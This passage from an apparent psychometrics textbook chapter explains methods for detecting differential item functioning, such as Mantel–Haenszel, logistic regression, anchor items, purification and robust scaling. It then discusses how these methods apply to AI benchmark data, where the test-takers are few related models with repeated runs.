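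A researcher tests for non-uniform DIF by checking whether the model fits significantly worse without β₃. If it doesn't, the researcher drops β₃ and tests β₂ to detect uniform DIF. The researcher can also test both terms at once to detect DIF of any kind. The order matters because, while β₃ is in the equation, β₂ measures the group difference only at θ = 0. If the two groups' curves cross there, β₂ will be zero even on an item with strong DIF.

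For the crossing item, with θ coded as 0 in the low band and 1 in the high band, β₂ is 1.10 and β₃ is −2.20. The focal group therefore has an advantage of 1.10 in log-odds in the low band and a disadvantage of the same size in the high band. Removing β₃ worsens the fit (χ² = 5.4, p = 0.02), so the regression detects the DIF that the Mantel–Haenszel procedure missed by averaging over the bands.

For the first invented item, the regression gives almost no interaction and a β₂ of −1.04. Multiplying β₂ by 2.35 gives −2.45, the same Δ as before. But the significance test for β₂, which has no continuity correction, gives a p-value of 0.03 instead of 0.06. The two methods therefore give the same effect size, but with only 80 people they differ on whether it is significant.

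Both methods use the total score in place of ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*, explain when this is safe. Under the Rasch model, the total score contains all the information about ability that is in the answers. If every item is free of DIF, people with the same total have the same chance of answering each item correctly, even if one group is more able on average. This no longer holds when items differ in discrimination, and an item without DIF can then appear to have it only because the groups differ in ability. Some researchers leave the studied item out of the total so that any DIF in that item doesn't distort the matching, but DIF in the remaining items still does.

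### Comparing item parameters

The third method estimates ability and the item parameters together from all the answers, so it doesn't need the total score as a stand-in. Lord's test applies the comparison of item curves from the previous section to an item's difficulty, dividing the difference between the two groups' separate estimates by its standard error:

z = (b_F − b_R) / √(Var(b_F) + Var(b_R))

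The subscripts F and R stand for the focal and reference groups, and Var is the variance of an estimate, the square of its standard error. Values of z beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level. Briggs's example of uniform DIF had difficulties of 0 and 0.8. If the standard error is 0.2 in both groups, z is 2.8 and the difference is significant. If it is 0.4, as it might be in smaller groups, z is 1.4 and the same difference is not significant. A version of the test that also compares discriminations can detect non-uniform DIF.

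A likelihood-ratio test serves the same purpose by applying Jöreskog's model comparison to a single item. One model holds the item's parameters equal across groups, and the other lets them differ. If freeing the item's difficulty and discrimination raises the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, from −5,210 to −5,206, the test statistic is twice the increase, or 8. With two freed parameters, the p-value is about 0.02.

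*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) used the method of separate estimates to look for uniform DIF in a new test of quantum computing concepts. It compared men with all other students, and students from underrepresented racial minorities with all others. The study estimated the item parameters separately in each group, linked them to a common scale, and used a chi-square test to check whether they were equal. It reported each difference in difficulty in log-odds units (logits) and on the ETS scale.

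### Anchor items

Linking the two groups' scales is the difficult step. The zero point of an IRT scale is set by convention, so analyzing two groups separately produces two scales with separate zeros. Researchers usually set each zero at the group's average ability. If one group is less able on average, every item will then look harder for that group, even on a test without DIF.

To put the groups on one scale, the researcher chooses anchor items, which are items assumed to work alike in both groups, and shifts one group's scale until the anchors line up. Take a Rasch test of three items whose difficulties are −1, 0 and 1 in group 1 and 0, 1 and 3 in group 2:

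| | Group 1 | Group 2, own scale | Group 2, anchored on items 1 and 2 | Group 2, anchored on item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average ability | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Anchoring on items 1 and 2 shifts group 2's scale down by 1, so those two items match and item 3 looks too hard for group 2. Anchoring on item 3 shifts the scale down by 2, so item 3 matches and items 1 and 2 look too easy for group 2. The second choice also doubles the estimated gap in ability.

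Both versions predict exactly the same data, so the answers cannot show which is right. In either version, an average member of group 2 has a 50% chance of answering item 1 correctly, because their ability equals the item's difficulty (both are −1 in one version and −2 in the other). A larger sample would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of the same differences.

Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that only the relative difficulty of items can be identified from the data. In the example, item 2 is harder than item 1 by 1 unit in both groups, so that pair is stable. Item 3 is harder than item 2 by 1 unit in group 1 and by 2 units in group 2, and no choice of anchor can change this. Bechger and Maris therefore test pairs of items. A significant result means that the relative difficulty of two items differs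 between the groups, but it doesn't show which item's difficulty changed. Their test is sound but less convenient, because a test developer has to make decisions about single items.

Bechger and Maris also show how unstable the results for single items can be. They analysed answers to six items from 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, some with vocational and some with general secondary schooling. Three IRT-based methods, one of them Lord's test, all flagged items 14, 16, 22 and 24. When Bechger and Maris removed items 14 and 16 and repeated the analysis, all three methods flagged item 3, which none had flagged before, and no longer flagged items 22 and 24. Agreement among the methods did not make the results reliable, because all three depended on the scale set by the remaining items.

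The choice of anchor can also decide who passes. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives an invented example in which pupils at the end of primary school and in the first year of secondary school answer three arithmetic items. One is a plain subtraction, one requires the rule that multiplication comes before addition, and one involves adding fractions. The difference in difficulty between the last two is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of the subtraction relative to them changes. A researcher who thinks that DIF items are always in the minority will anchor on the last two, while one who looks at the curriculum might anchor on the subtraction, because it is the only item that both groups should find easy. The two models fit equally well, yet half of the second group passes with one anchor and about 10% with the other.

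Bechger and Maris call the belief that DIF items are a minority an opinion. It is still a sensible starting point if DIF comes from unrelated causes, such as an ambiguous word in one question and an unfamiliar setting in another, because these are unlikely to shift most items by the same amount. The belief is much harder to justify if one cause affects many items at once.

*A Different View on DIF* reports a real case in which two groups of 12-year-olds, 424 on a computer and 572 on paper, took the same 15 items from an intelligence test. The items looked identical in both forms, but about 22% of the pairwise comparisons were significant at the 5% level. The items seemed to fall into three clusters of seven, five and three, and within each cluster the relative difficulties were much the same in both groups. The largest cluster contained fewer than half the items, so the majority rule could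 not identify an anchor.

### Purification

Matching on total scores has the same problem, because every item in the total serves as an anchor. Suppose five items on a 20-item Rasch test are each 1 unit too hard for the focal group and the other 15 are fair. Matching on the total treats the average item difficulty as roughly equal for the two groups, although it is 0.25 units higher for the focal group. The five faulty items will then look only about 0.75 units too hard, and the 15 fair ones about 0.25 units too easy. In a large enough sample, all 20 items will differ significantly between the groups.

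Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests in which at most 10% of the items had DIF. With samples of 10,000 and strong DIF in those items, 44% of the fair items also showed statistically significant DIF. The effect-size rule rated all of these false alarms as negligible.

A common remedy is purification. According to Zieky, ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes the items with high DIF values from the matching score, and calculates the final statistics with the modified score. Other versions repeat these steps until the set of flagged items stops changing. In the 20-item example, the five faulty items have a Δ of about −1.8 in the first round and the fair ones about 0.6. Removing the five leaves only the fair items in the matching score, so the second round gives correct results.

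Purification fails when too many items have DIF in the same direction. If 10 of 20 items are 1 unit too hard for the focal group, the first round will show those 10 as 0.5 units too hard and the other 10 as 0.5 units too easy. The researcher then has no statistical reason to remove one half and keep the other. Halpin (2024), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, notes that purification already stops controlling false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items have DIF in the same direction. Even a stable set of anchors may still be unfair, because each round uses the previous round's anchors to choose the next.

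### Robust scaling

Halpin avoids the search for anchors by treating items with DIF as outliers. The method fits an IRT model to each group separately, then uses each item to estimate the ability gap between the groups. In the three-item example above, items 1 and 2 both imply that group 2 is 1 unit less able, and item 3 implies 2 units. If no item had DIF, the estimates would differ only by sampling error, and the standard errors from the IRT analyses show how much to expect.

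Halpin's procedure looks for the value around which most of the estimates cluster. It gives an item less weight the further its estimate lies from that value. An item whose estimate lies beyond a certain limit, which depends on the false-alarm rate the researcher has chosen, gets no weight and is flagged. An ordinary average of 1, 1 and 2 would be 1.33, which would make all three items look slightly wrong. With precise data, the robust estimate would be 1, and only item 3 would stand out.

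With a suitable starting value, faulty items cannot pull the estimate arbitrarily far off as long as they make up less than half of the test. Halpin calls this kind of guarantee quite weak, since an estimate can stay within bounds and still be wrong. In his simulations, the procedure compares favorably with existing methods. It tolerates a larger share of faulty items than ordinary purification and doesn't require anchors to be named in advance. But it still relies on the majority assumption, and on the intelligence test with clusters of seven, five and three items, no cluster had a majority.

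Some other methods choose the scale on which the total amount of DIF is smallest. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five Rasch items whose true DIF effects are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Anchoring on the fifth item changes these to −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, so the three fair items appear to have DIF and the item with the most DIF appears fair. The absolute values add up to 2.6 on this scale and 1.4 on the correct one, so choosing the smallest total recovers the true effects. For Rasch items, this means setting the median effect to zero. If the third item also had an effect of 0.6, however, the median would be 0.6, and the method would treat the third and fourth items as fair and report DIF of −0.6 in the first two, which are the only fair items on the test.

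Wallin and Huang also warn that ordinary p-values are unreliable when researchers use the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the items. The usual formulas treat the anchors as known in advance, so they leave out the uncertainty in choosing them. Chen and colleagues (2023) developed tests and confidence intervals that need no anchors in advance, but these depend on the assumption that the correct scale is the one with the smallest total DIF.

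### Testing many items

A researcher who tests every item at the 5% level should expect false alarms. On a 30-item test with no DIF, 1.5 items will be significant on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79% if the tests are independent. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,257 items, there would be about 613 false alarms on average if no item had DIF.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of items. An item on MMLU-Pro would then need a p-value below 0.000004, which only very strong DIF or very large groups can produce. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it aims to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5% on average, rather than prevent any. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 30 items, it compares the smallest with 0.05/30, or 0.0017, the next with twice that, and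 so on. It then flags the last item that meets its limit and all items ranked before it.

*The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) applied this procedure to a 30-item physics test, comparing 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 in South Africa. The study tested each item within a model that classifies students by the skills they have mastered. It measured the size of the DIF with Cohen's h, which is calculated from the groups' success rates, and counted values of 0.5 or more as high. If success rates are not adjusted for ability, Cohen's h measures impact rather than DIF. Item 1 in the first section's table has no DIF, but its unadjusted h would be about 0.76, which would count as high DIF.

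Corrections for multiple testing assume that each individual test has its intended false-alarm rate. Kim notes in *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* that the number of questions, the sample size and other factors can affect this rate. These corrections also don't remove errors caused by a bad anchor, because the resulting differences are not due to chance and become more statistically significant as the sample grows.

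### How large is large?

Almost any difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample, so the judgement about an item often depends on the size of the difference, which can be measured in several ways besides Δ. According to *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992), ETS uses the Mantel–Haenszel procedure to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Standardization averages the gap in success rates across the score bands. For the invented item with 80 test-takers, the gaps are 25 and 20 percentage points, which average to 22.5. SIBTEST, which also matches on scores, measures a weighted average gap too. Users of logistic regression often report ΔR², the improvement in a measure of fit when the model includes the DIF terms.

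Researchers set the limits for "moderate" and "large" separately for each measure, at different times and on different grounds. ΔR² has two competing pairs of limits. Zumbo and Thomas (1997) borrowed 0.13 and 0.26 from general guidelines for correlations, while Jodoin and Gierl (2001) derived 0.035 and 0.07 from a simulation that linked ΔR² to SIBTEST. An item with a ΔR² of 0.10 is therefore negligible under the first pair and large under the second.

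Cichrová and colleagues compared the limits in a simulation with 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length, ability difference, and type and amount of DIF, each repeated 1,000 times. They defined the true amount of DIF as the area between the two groups' item curves, and counted a classification as correct if it matched the category of that area. For uniform DIF in the two-parameter model, the area equals the difference in difficulty. On an item with a discrimination of 1, the ETS limits of 1 and 1.5 correspond to differences of 0.426 and 0.638 (the limits divided by 2.35).

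They kept the old limits for Δ and proposed new ones for the other measures, some of which are shown here with the share of items with uniform DIF that each set classified correctly:

| Measure | Old limits | Correct | New limits | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ (Mantel–Haenszel) | 1 and 1.5 | 59% | unchanged | 59% |
| SIBTEST | 0.059 and 0.088 | 42% | 0.085 and 0.122 | 51% |
| ΔR² | 0.035 and 0.07 | 27% | 0.010 and 0.021 | 63% |
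| Standardized gap, weighted by all test-takers | 0.05 and 0.10 | 52% | 0.084 and 0.116 | 62% |

The old limits for ΔR² were far too high. Many items with a true difference of 0.8, well into the "large" range, were classified as negligible or not significant. SIBTEST and the standardized gap, by contrast, exaggerated small effects. For non-uniform DIF, the old ΔR² limits classified items correctly only 9% of the time. New limits of 0.002 and 0.008 raised this to 42%. Nearly half of the items with non-uniform DIF did not reach significance in the regression test.

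The new limits make results from different methods easier to compare, but with a success rate of about 60%, many labels are still wrong. The limits are also based on the ETS convention. The simulation shows which value of ΔR² corresponds to a Δ of 1.5, but it cannot show whether a Δ of 1.5 harms a test. Cichrová and colleagues intend the limits only for items with two possible scores and for comparisons between two groups.

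They also tried both sets of limits on survey answers from 180,553 adolescents about how often they had eight health complaints. At the same overall level of complaints, 15-year-olds were more likely than 11-year-olds to report difficulty sleeping (about 83% versus 70% at one such level). Under the old limits, this item's DIF was negligible by ΔR², moderate by the standardized gap and large by Δ. Under the new ones, it was moderate by ΔR², negligible, though only just, by the standardized gap weighted by all respondents, and still large by Δ. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures themselves, because Δ depends on the ratio of the odds and the standardized gap on percentage points.

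## What changes when the test-takers are language models

Psychometricians designed the methods in the previous section for hundreds or thousands of people who each take a short test once. An AI benchmark usually has far fewer test-takers and far more items. Some of the models may be derived from others, and a researcher can run each model as often as the budget allows. These differences can hide real DIF and produce false positives.

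### How item response theory reached AI

In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) as test-takers and the examples as items. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied the idea to language in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They asked many people to judge whether one sentence follows from another, used the answers to estimate each sentence pair's difficulty and discrimination, and placed AI systems on the same scale. Systems with high accuracy did not always get high ability estimates. Because the item properties were estimated from people's answers, the comparison was valid only if the items worked the same way for people and machines.

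Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative*, estimated item properties from the answers of AI systems instead. They used more than 100 systems from the leaderboard of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, to rank the systems and look for faulty questions.

More recent work mostly aims to save money, because running a large model on thousands of items is expensive. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 models and used it to choose items for new ones. Their method estimates a new model's ability, gives it the most informative remaining item, and repeats. It measures how informative an item is by its Fisher information:

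I = a²P(1 − P)

P is the model's chance of success and a is the item's discrimination. P(1 − P) is largest when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. At that point, an item with a = 2 is 16 times as informative as one with a = 0.5. Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on versions of six models saved at different stages of training. With 10 items per benchmark, its average error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method using the same number of items.

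*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and reports that 1–3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) predicts a question's difficulty from its content, before any model has answered it.

These methods usually assume that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every model. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, a study of 38 models on medical questions, describes IRT's item characteristics as independent of the sample of test-takers. This holds only if the IRT model is correct, which includes having no DIF. A DIF test checks this assumption, and most studies that rely on it need the check, because items with DIF can bias ability estimates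 more when the test is short. Suppose that five of a benchmark's 500 equally informative items are 1 unit too hard for one model family. They lower the family's estimated ability by about 0.01 units on the full benchmark, but by 0.1 if all five are among 50 selected items.

Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that shared item properties were accurate enough for the models they studied. But they fitted these properties without any post-trained models (those trained further, for example to follow instructions), and the six test models were still in their initial training. Their results therefore do not establish that the same properties hold for finished chatbots.

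### Simulated benchmarks with known answers

Nobody knows the true difficulty of a real benchmark item, so researchers cannot check their estimates against it. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used simulated data instead. It generated response matrices under three common IRT models, using item properties and ability distributions derived from six widely used benchmarks. It then examined how reliable the conclusions from four estimation tools were across 18,000 simulation conditions.

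Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical tool among the four, assumes a distribution of abilities, usually a normal curve, and finds the item properties that make the observed answers most likely on average over that distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many sets of abilities and item properties, favouring those that fit both the answers and the researcher's prior assumptions. Variational inference saves time by replacing the exact range of plausible values with a simpler approximation. A pseudo-Siamese estimator uses two neural networks, one for the models and one for the items, and combines their outputs in an IRT formula.

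Jiang and colleagues found that classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Tools that do scale can give unreliable item properties, and even unreliable rankings, when there are few models or their abilities aren't normally distributed. The study also identifies conditions in which IRT does support claims about AI benchmarks. But in practice, it is common to have the problematic combination of many items and a small or unevenly spread set of models.

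*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the pseudo-Siamese estimator and used it to analyse 12 models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 2¹², or 4,096, patterns, so on average at least ten items share each pattern, and nothing in the answers distinguishes those items. Under the one-parameter model, an item's estimated difficulty would depend only on how many of the 12 models got it right, so it could take at most 13 values.

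Zhou and colleagues also report that smaller benchmarks built from selected items agree better with human preferences. That result can be correct even if the estimates for single items are poor, because errors partly cancel over a large selection. A DIF test concerns a single item, so errors cannot cancel in this way, and it requires separate estimates of that item's properties in two groups that are each smaller than the whole pool.

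Passing technical checks on the fitting procedure does not remove the problem. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), the one-parameter model passed standard MCMC checks on every benchmark. These checks detect when an algorithm has not converged, but an algorithm can converge and still produce a very uncertain estimate.

### Few models and many items

The MMLU-Pro table from the first section has 48 models and 12,257 items. Suppose a researcher divides the models into two groups of 24 and uses Lord's test to compare each item's difficulty between the groups. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's estimated difficulty is 1/√ΣP(1 − P), where the sum runs over the models in the group. If P(1 − P) averages 0.2, the standard error is 0.46 in each group and 0.65 for the difference.

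A difference must then reach about 1.27 units to be significant at the 5% level, enough to lower a model's chance of success from 50% to 22%. On the ETS scale this is a Δ of about 3, twice the minimum for large DIF. With a Bonferroni correction for all 12,257 items, the difference must reach about 3 units, which would lower a 50% chance to 5%. Without the correction, the researcher would need about 190 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting DIF at the ETS minimum for "large" on a single item.

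Easy items cause another problem. If every model in a group has a 95% chance of answering an item correctly, there is a 29% chance that all 24 will get it right. If they all do, the item's difficulty in that group has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, and any number the software reports comes from its prior assumptions.

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure also has trouble, because with 12,258 possible total scores and 48 models, hardly any two models will have the same total. A band that contains models from only one group adds nothing to either sum in the formula for α, so bands of equal scores would leave almost no data. Wider bands contain both groups, but their members differ more in ability, and some of that difference will look like DIF.

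A long benchmark can estimate a model's ability precisely. If all its items measure the same ability, the standard error is about 0.02 with 12,257 Rasch items, compared with 0.41 with 30. Logistic regression can use these estimates directly, without grouping models into ability bands. A researcher can also test a set of items together, such as all those on geometry. The standard error of the difference in difficulty could fall from 0.65 for one item to about 0.065 for the average of 100. It will fall that far only if models within each group do not differ in their skill at geometry, because 24 models still provide only 24 observations of that skill.

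*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers and evaluators should publish results for every item, which would let researchers assemble larger response matrices.

### Clustered abilities

School tests often have many students at every level of ability. Models may instead form clusters, as when a leaderboard contains several large commercial systems and many small open ones. In *Messier* (2026), which collects results from many benchmarks for AI agents, the estimated abilities have a long tail of weak models (a skewness of −0.98, where a symmetric distribution has 0).

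Clusters harm a DIF test most when they coincide with the groups being compared. Suppose all the models in family A have an ability of 2 and all those in family B have an ability of 0. An item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2 for everyone, so it has no DIF. Family A succeeds 88% of the time and family B 12%. The Rasch model, which fixes discrimination at 1, needs a difficulty of 0 to fit family A's results and a difficulty of 2 to fit family B's. The item therefore appears to be 2 units harder for family B than for family A.

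Under the two-parameter model, one steep curve for both families predicts exactly the same success rates in these data as two flatter curves with different difficulties, so the researcher cannot tell which description is correct. The researcher needs models of intermediate ability, preferably from both families, because more runs or more models at the same two ability levels would not help.

Another kind of clustering occurs at the top of a benchmark, where the best models get nearly everything right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a further chapter of the textbook, gives a formula for how reliably a benchmark measures models at a given ability θ:

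ρ(θ) = 1 − 1/(I(θ)σ²)

I(θ) is the sum of P(1 − P) over all the items, and σ² is the variance of ability among the models. With 500 items of difficulty 0 and σ² = 1, reliability is 0.99 at θ = 0, 0.70 at θ = 5 and 0.19 at θ = 6, where a model makes only one or two errors on average. Two frontier models with the same near-perfect score may therefore differ considerably in ability, and a researcher who matches them on that score can mistake the difference for DIF on the few items that either model gets wrong.

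### Models that descend from other models

The usual significance tests treat each test-taker as independent evidence. Many models, however, are made by fine-tuning the same base model, which means training it a little further, so they can inherit its odd gaps and strengths.

Stanford AIMS Lab represents such peculiarities with an extra term in the Rasch model:

logit P = θ − β + γ

Logit P is the log-odds of success, β is the item's difficulty, and γ is one model's advantage or disadvantage on one item beyond what its ability predicts. A model that has memorised an item's answer has a large γ on that item. These deviations largely cancel across unrelated models. If ten fine-tuned models inherit the same deviation from one base model, the analysis counts them as ten observations although the deviation arose once.

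Suppose a researcher compares models that have had a certain kind of training with models that haven't. Each group has 50 models, ten from each of five base models. Among equally able models, the results of two from the same base model on an item have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation increases the variance of a group's average result by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of models from each base model and r is the correlation. Here the factor is 5.5, so the 50 models provide about as much information as nine unrelated ones. If the researcher ignores this, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% will have an actual rate of about 40%.

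A researcher can avoid these false alarms by treating the base model as the unit of analysis, but this shows how little evidence there is. Ten base models can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so a permutation test, which compares the observed split with all the others, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008. On a benchmark as long as MMLU-Pro, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag no items unless about 1,950 of them reached that minimum.

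Researchers have also tried to overcome the shortage of models by training more. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) trained about 1,000 models on deliberately damaged data and used their answers to estimate item properties. This provides a wide range of ability at low cost, but models with the same design and data source may share weaknesses. They cannot replace a varied sample for testing whether an item works the same way across designs.

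### Repeated runs of one model

Many AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. A researcher who runs ten models five times each has 50 rows of data but only ten test-takers.

The invented item from the previous section had a chi-square of 3.5 with 80 test-takers. Suppose those test-takers were models that each gave the same answer on all five runs, and the researcher entered every run as a separate test-taker. The chi-square would rise to about 21.7, and the item would move from category A to category C, even though the repeated runs added no information about either group.

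*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) handles repeated runs more appropriately in its simulations. It gives each model one ability and treats the model's number of successes in five runs as a single count that follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in five tosses of a weighted coin. But Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially for AI agents. Adding a parameter for the extra variation markedly improved the fit on both AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents.

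Repeated runs help separate a model's lasting peculiarities (γ) from luck. With one run per item, a failure could come from either. But more runs reduce only the error due to luck. Suppose that on one item, lasting differences between equally able models contribute a variance of 0.1 to the results, and luck on a single run contributes another 0.1. With ten models in a group, the standard error of the group's success rate is 14 percentage points after one run and 11 after five, and it stays above 10 however many runs are added. Doubling the number of unrelated models would lower it to 10 after a single run.

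### No defined population of models

A p-value describes what would happen if a researcher drew new samples from the same population. In educational testing, that population may be all candidates for a licence or all pupils in a school year. No comparable list of language models exists, and it is unclear whether one should count every fine-tuned copy, only major releases, or each model in proportion to its use.

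Researchers therefore use whichever models are available and suit their purpose. Hofmann and colleagues excluded post-trained models from their pool of 102. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used a similar public leaderboard but chose the best instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, 102 for one benchmark and 103 for another. If an item has DIF between base and instruction-tuned models, neither pool gives its correct difficulty for "language models" in general.

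A researcher can still draw firm conclusions by narrowing the claim. To show that ten particular models do worse on an item than ten others of equal ability, the researcher only needs to repeat the runs until chance variation is negligible, because the claim covers only those twenty models. A claim about a developer's models in general, including its next release, treats the tested models as a sample, so the number of independent models matters far more than the number of runs. This wider claim can also become false later if the developer changes its training data or the item leaks into that data.

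### Setting the cut-off by simulation

One safeguard is to derive the significance threshold from simulations based on the real data instead of using the textbook value. The researcher first fits an IRT model with no group differences to the real response matrix, then uses the fitted abilities and item properties to generate, say, 1,000 artificial matrices with the same language models, groups, items and missing cells. None of these matrices contains DIF, so every item that the DIF test flags in them is a false alarm. The researcher records the largest DIF statistic in each matrix and sets the cut-off at the value that only 5% of them exceed. The chance of at least one false alarm on the whole benchmark is then about 5%.

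This procedure accounts for small groups and uneven abilities without relying on large-sample formulas. It also accounts for the choice of anchors if the researcher repeats that choice in every artificial matrix. Shuffling the group labels among the real models would be simpler, but it would remove any real difference in ability between the groups, and that difference can itself cause false alarms.

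The cut-off is reliable only if the simulation is realistic. If half of the real models share a base model but the researcher generates each model's answers independently, the artificial matrices will vary too little and the cut-off will be too low. The simulation has to give related models the same inherited peculiarities and treat repeated runs as runs of one model. Simulation also cannot correct a wrong formula. In the example of the two clusters, a simulation based on the Rasch model would confirm the false DIF, because the artificial data would contain no steep items.

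### Splitting the models by owner

Another safeguard is to look for DIF in one part of the pool and confirm it in another. An ordinary random split puts closely related models on both sides, so a quirk they inherited will appear to replicate. Dhar and colleagues refitted their IRT models on separate halves of the pool and found strong agreement on item properties within each language. This is good evidence against large random errors, but weaker evidence that the item properties hold for other models if related models fell on both sides of the split.

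To avoid this, the researcher assigns all models released by the same organisation to the same half. The split also eases the problem of multiple testing. If the researcher flags 100 of 12,257 items in the first half, only those 100 need testing in the second, and a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.000004. However, each half has fewer models, so the researcher may miss moderate DIF in both.

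Models from different owners can still be related. Many organisations publish fine-tuned versions of Llama, for example, and some train their models on a competitor's outputs. Where the base model is known, it is safer to keep all its descendants in the same half. A split by owner also cannot confirm a difference between two owners, because each half would need models from both. To compare Llama with Qwen, the researcher could divide each family by base model instead. When the groups each include models from several owners, as with base and instruction-tuned models, it helps to repeat the analysis with one owner left out each time. If an item's DIF disappears only when a certain owner's models are left out, it probably comes from those models and not from instruction tuning.

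## Comparing groups of models on existing benchmarks

Many benchmarks have public tables of every model's result on every item, so researchers can look for DIF without running any models. Three studies from September and October 2026 did this for model families and developers, and each found items on which equally able models from different groups had different success rates. In one of the studies, scoring models only on items with little DIF barely changed the overall ranking but reversed many comparisons between models with nearly equal scores. These findings do not prove that the items are faulty, because a benchmark that draws on several abilities can produce the same pattern.

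### How a second ability produces DIF

Suppose a benchmark has 50 items on factual recall and 50 on reasoning. Two model families have the same average score but different strengths:

| | Recall items | Reasoning items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Family B | 60% | 80% | 70% |

A researcher who matches models on total score will treat the two families as equally able. On each recall item, the odds of success are 4 for family A and 1.5 for family B. The odds ratio is 2.67 and the absolute value of Δ is 2.3, above the ETS minimum of 1.5 for large DIF (category C). The reasoning items show a difference of the same size in the other direction. With enough models, all 100 items would fall in category C, even though every item measures its intended ability in the same way for both families.

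The DIF disappears once the researcher matches models on the ability the item requires. A stronger model from family B might score 80% on recall and 91% on reasoning. Its total is higher than that of the family A models in the table, but it is equally good at recall and does equally well on the recall items. If an item requires both abilities, the researcher has to match models on both.

Research on educational tests had already demonstrated this effect, as Ackerman and Ma (2025) note in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*. Knowing which abilities the matching score reflects can reduce false alarms, according to *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*.

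Which items show DIF depends on the mix of items in the benchmark. Suppose 90 items test recall and 10 test reasoning, and family A's advantage over family B is 1 unit larger on recall than on reasoning. Matching models on total score makes the families roughly equal on the average item. The recall items then look about 0.1 units too easy for family A, and the reasoning items about 0.9 units too hard. A DIF test would flag only the reasoning items, and a researcher might conclude that they are defective, although they would be ordinary items on a reasoning benchmark.

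### Near ties on five benchmarks

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) allowed for many abilities before looking for DIF. They used published answers to five benchmarks: MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover academic subjects; BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks; HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues; and WinoGrande, where it works out what an ambiguous word refers to. The answer tables contain between 1,823 and 5,000 models. They sorted the models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi, and Mistral (including Mixtral).

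Their formula adds a family term to an IRT model with several abilities:

logit P = η − b + δ

Here b is the item's difficulty, η is the contribution of the model's abilities, which each item weights differently, and δ is the remaining advantage or disadvantage for the model's family on that item. For each item, the five families' values of δ add up to zero, and the gap between the largest and the smallest is the item's DIF score. The number of abilities came from a search that tried values up to 256 and compared how well each predicted the answers of held-out models, without using the family labels. The search selected 8 abilities for WinoGrande, 128 for BBH and MMLU, and numbers in between for MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag.

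Zheng and Yang then rescored the models on low-DIF items alone. They split the owners (the accounts that had uploaded the models) in half. Using one half, they kept the 50% of items with the lowest DIF scores, choosing separately within each subject or task and within bands of difficulty. They weighted these items to keep the mix of topics and difficulty the same. They scored models from the other half on these items, then swapped the halves. Each owner contributed only one model per family to the ranking. Since any shorter test will change some rankings, they also drew 1,000 random item sets of the same size and mix for comparison.

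The overall order hardly moved. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5–4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families reversed. The picture was very different for near ties, which Zheng and Yang defined as pairs of models from different owners with full scores at most one percentage point apart:

| Benchmark | Near ties between families | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Excess (points) | Excess within families (points) | Excess between families, second method (points) |
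|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 10.5 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
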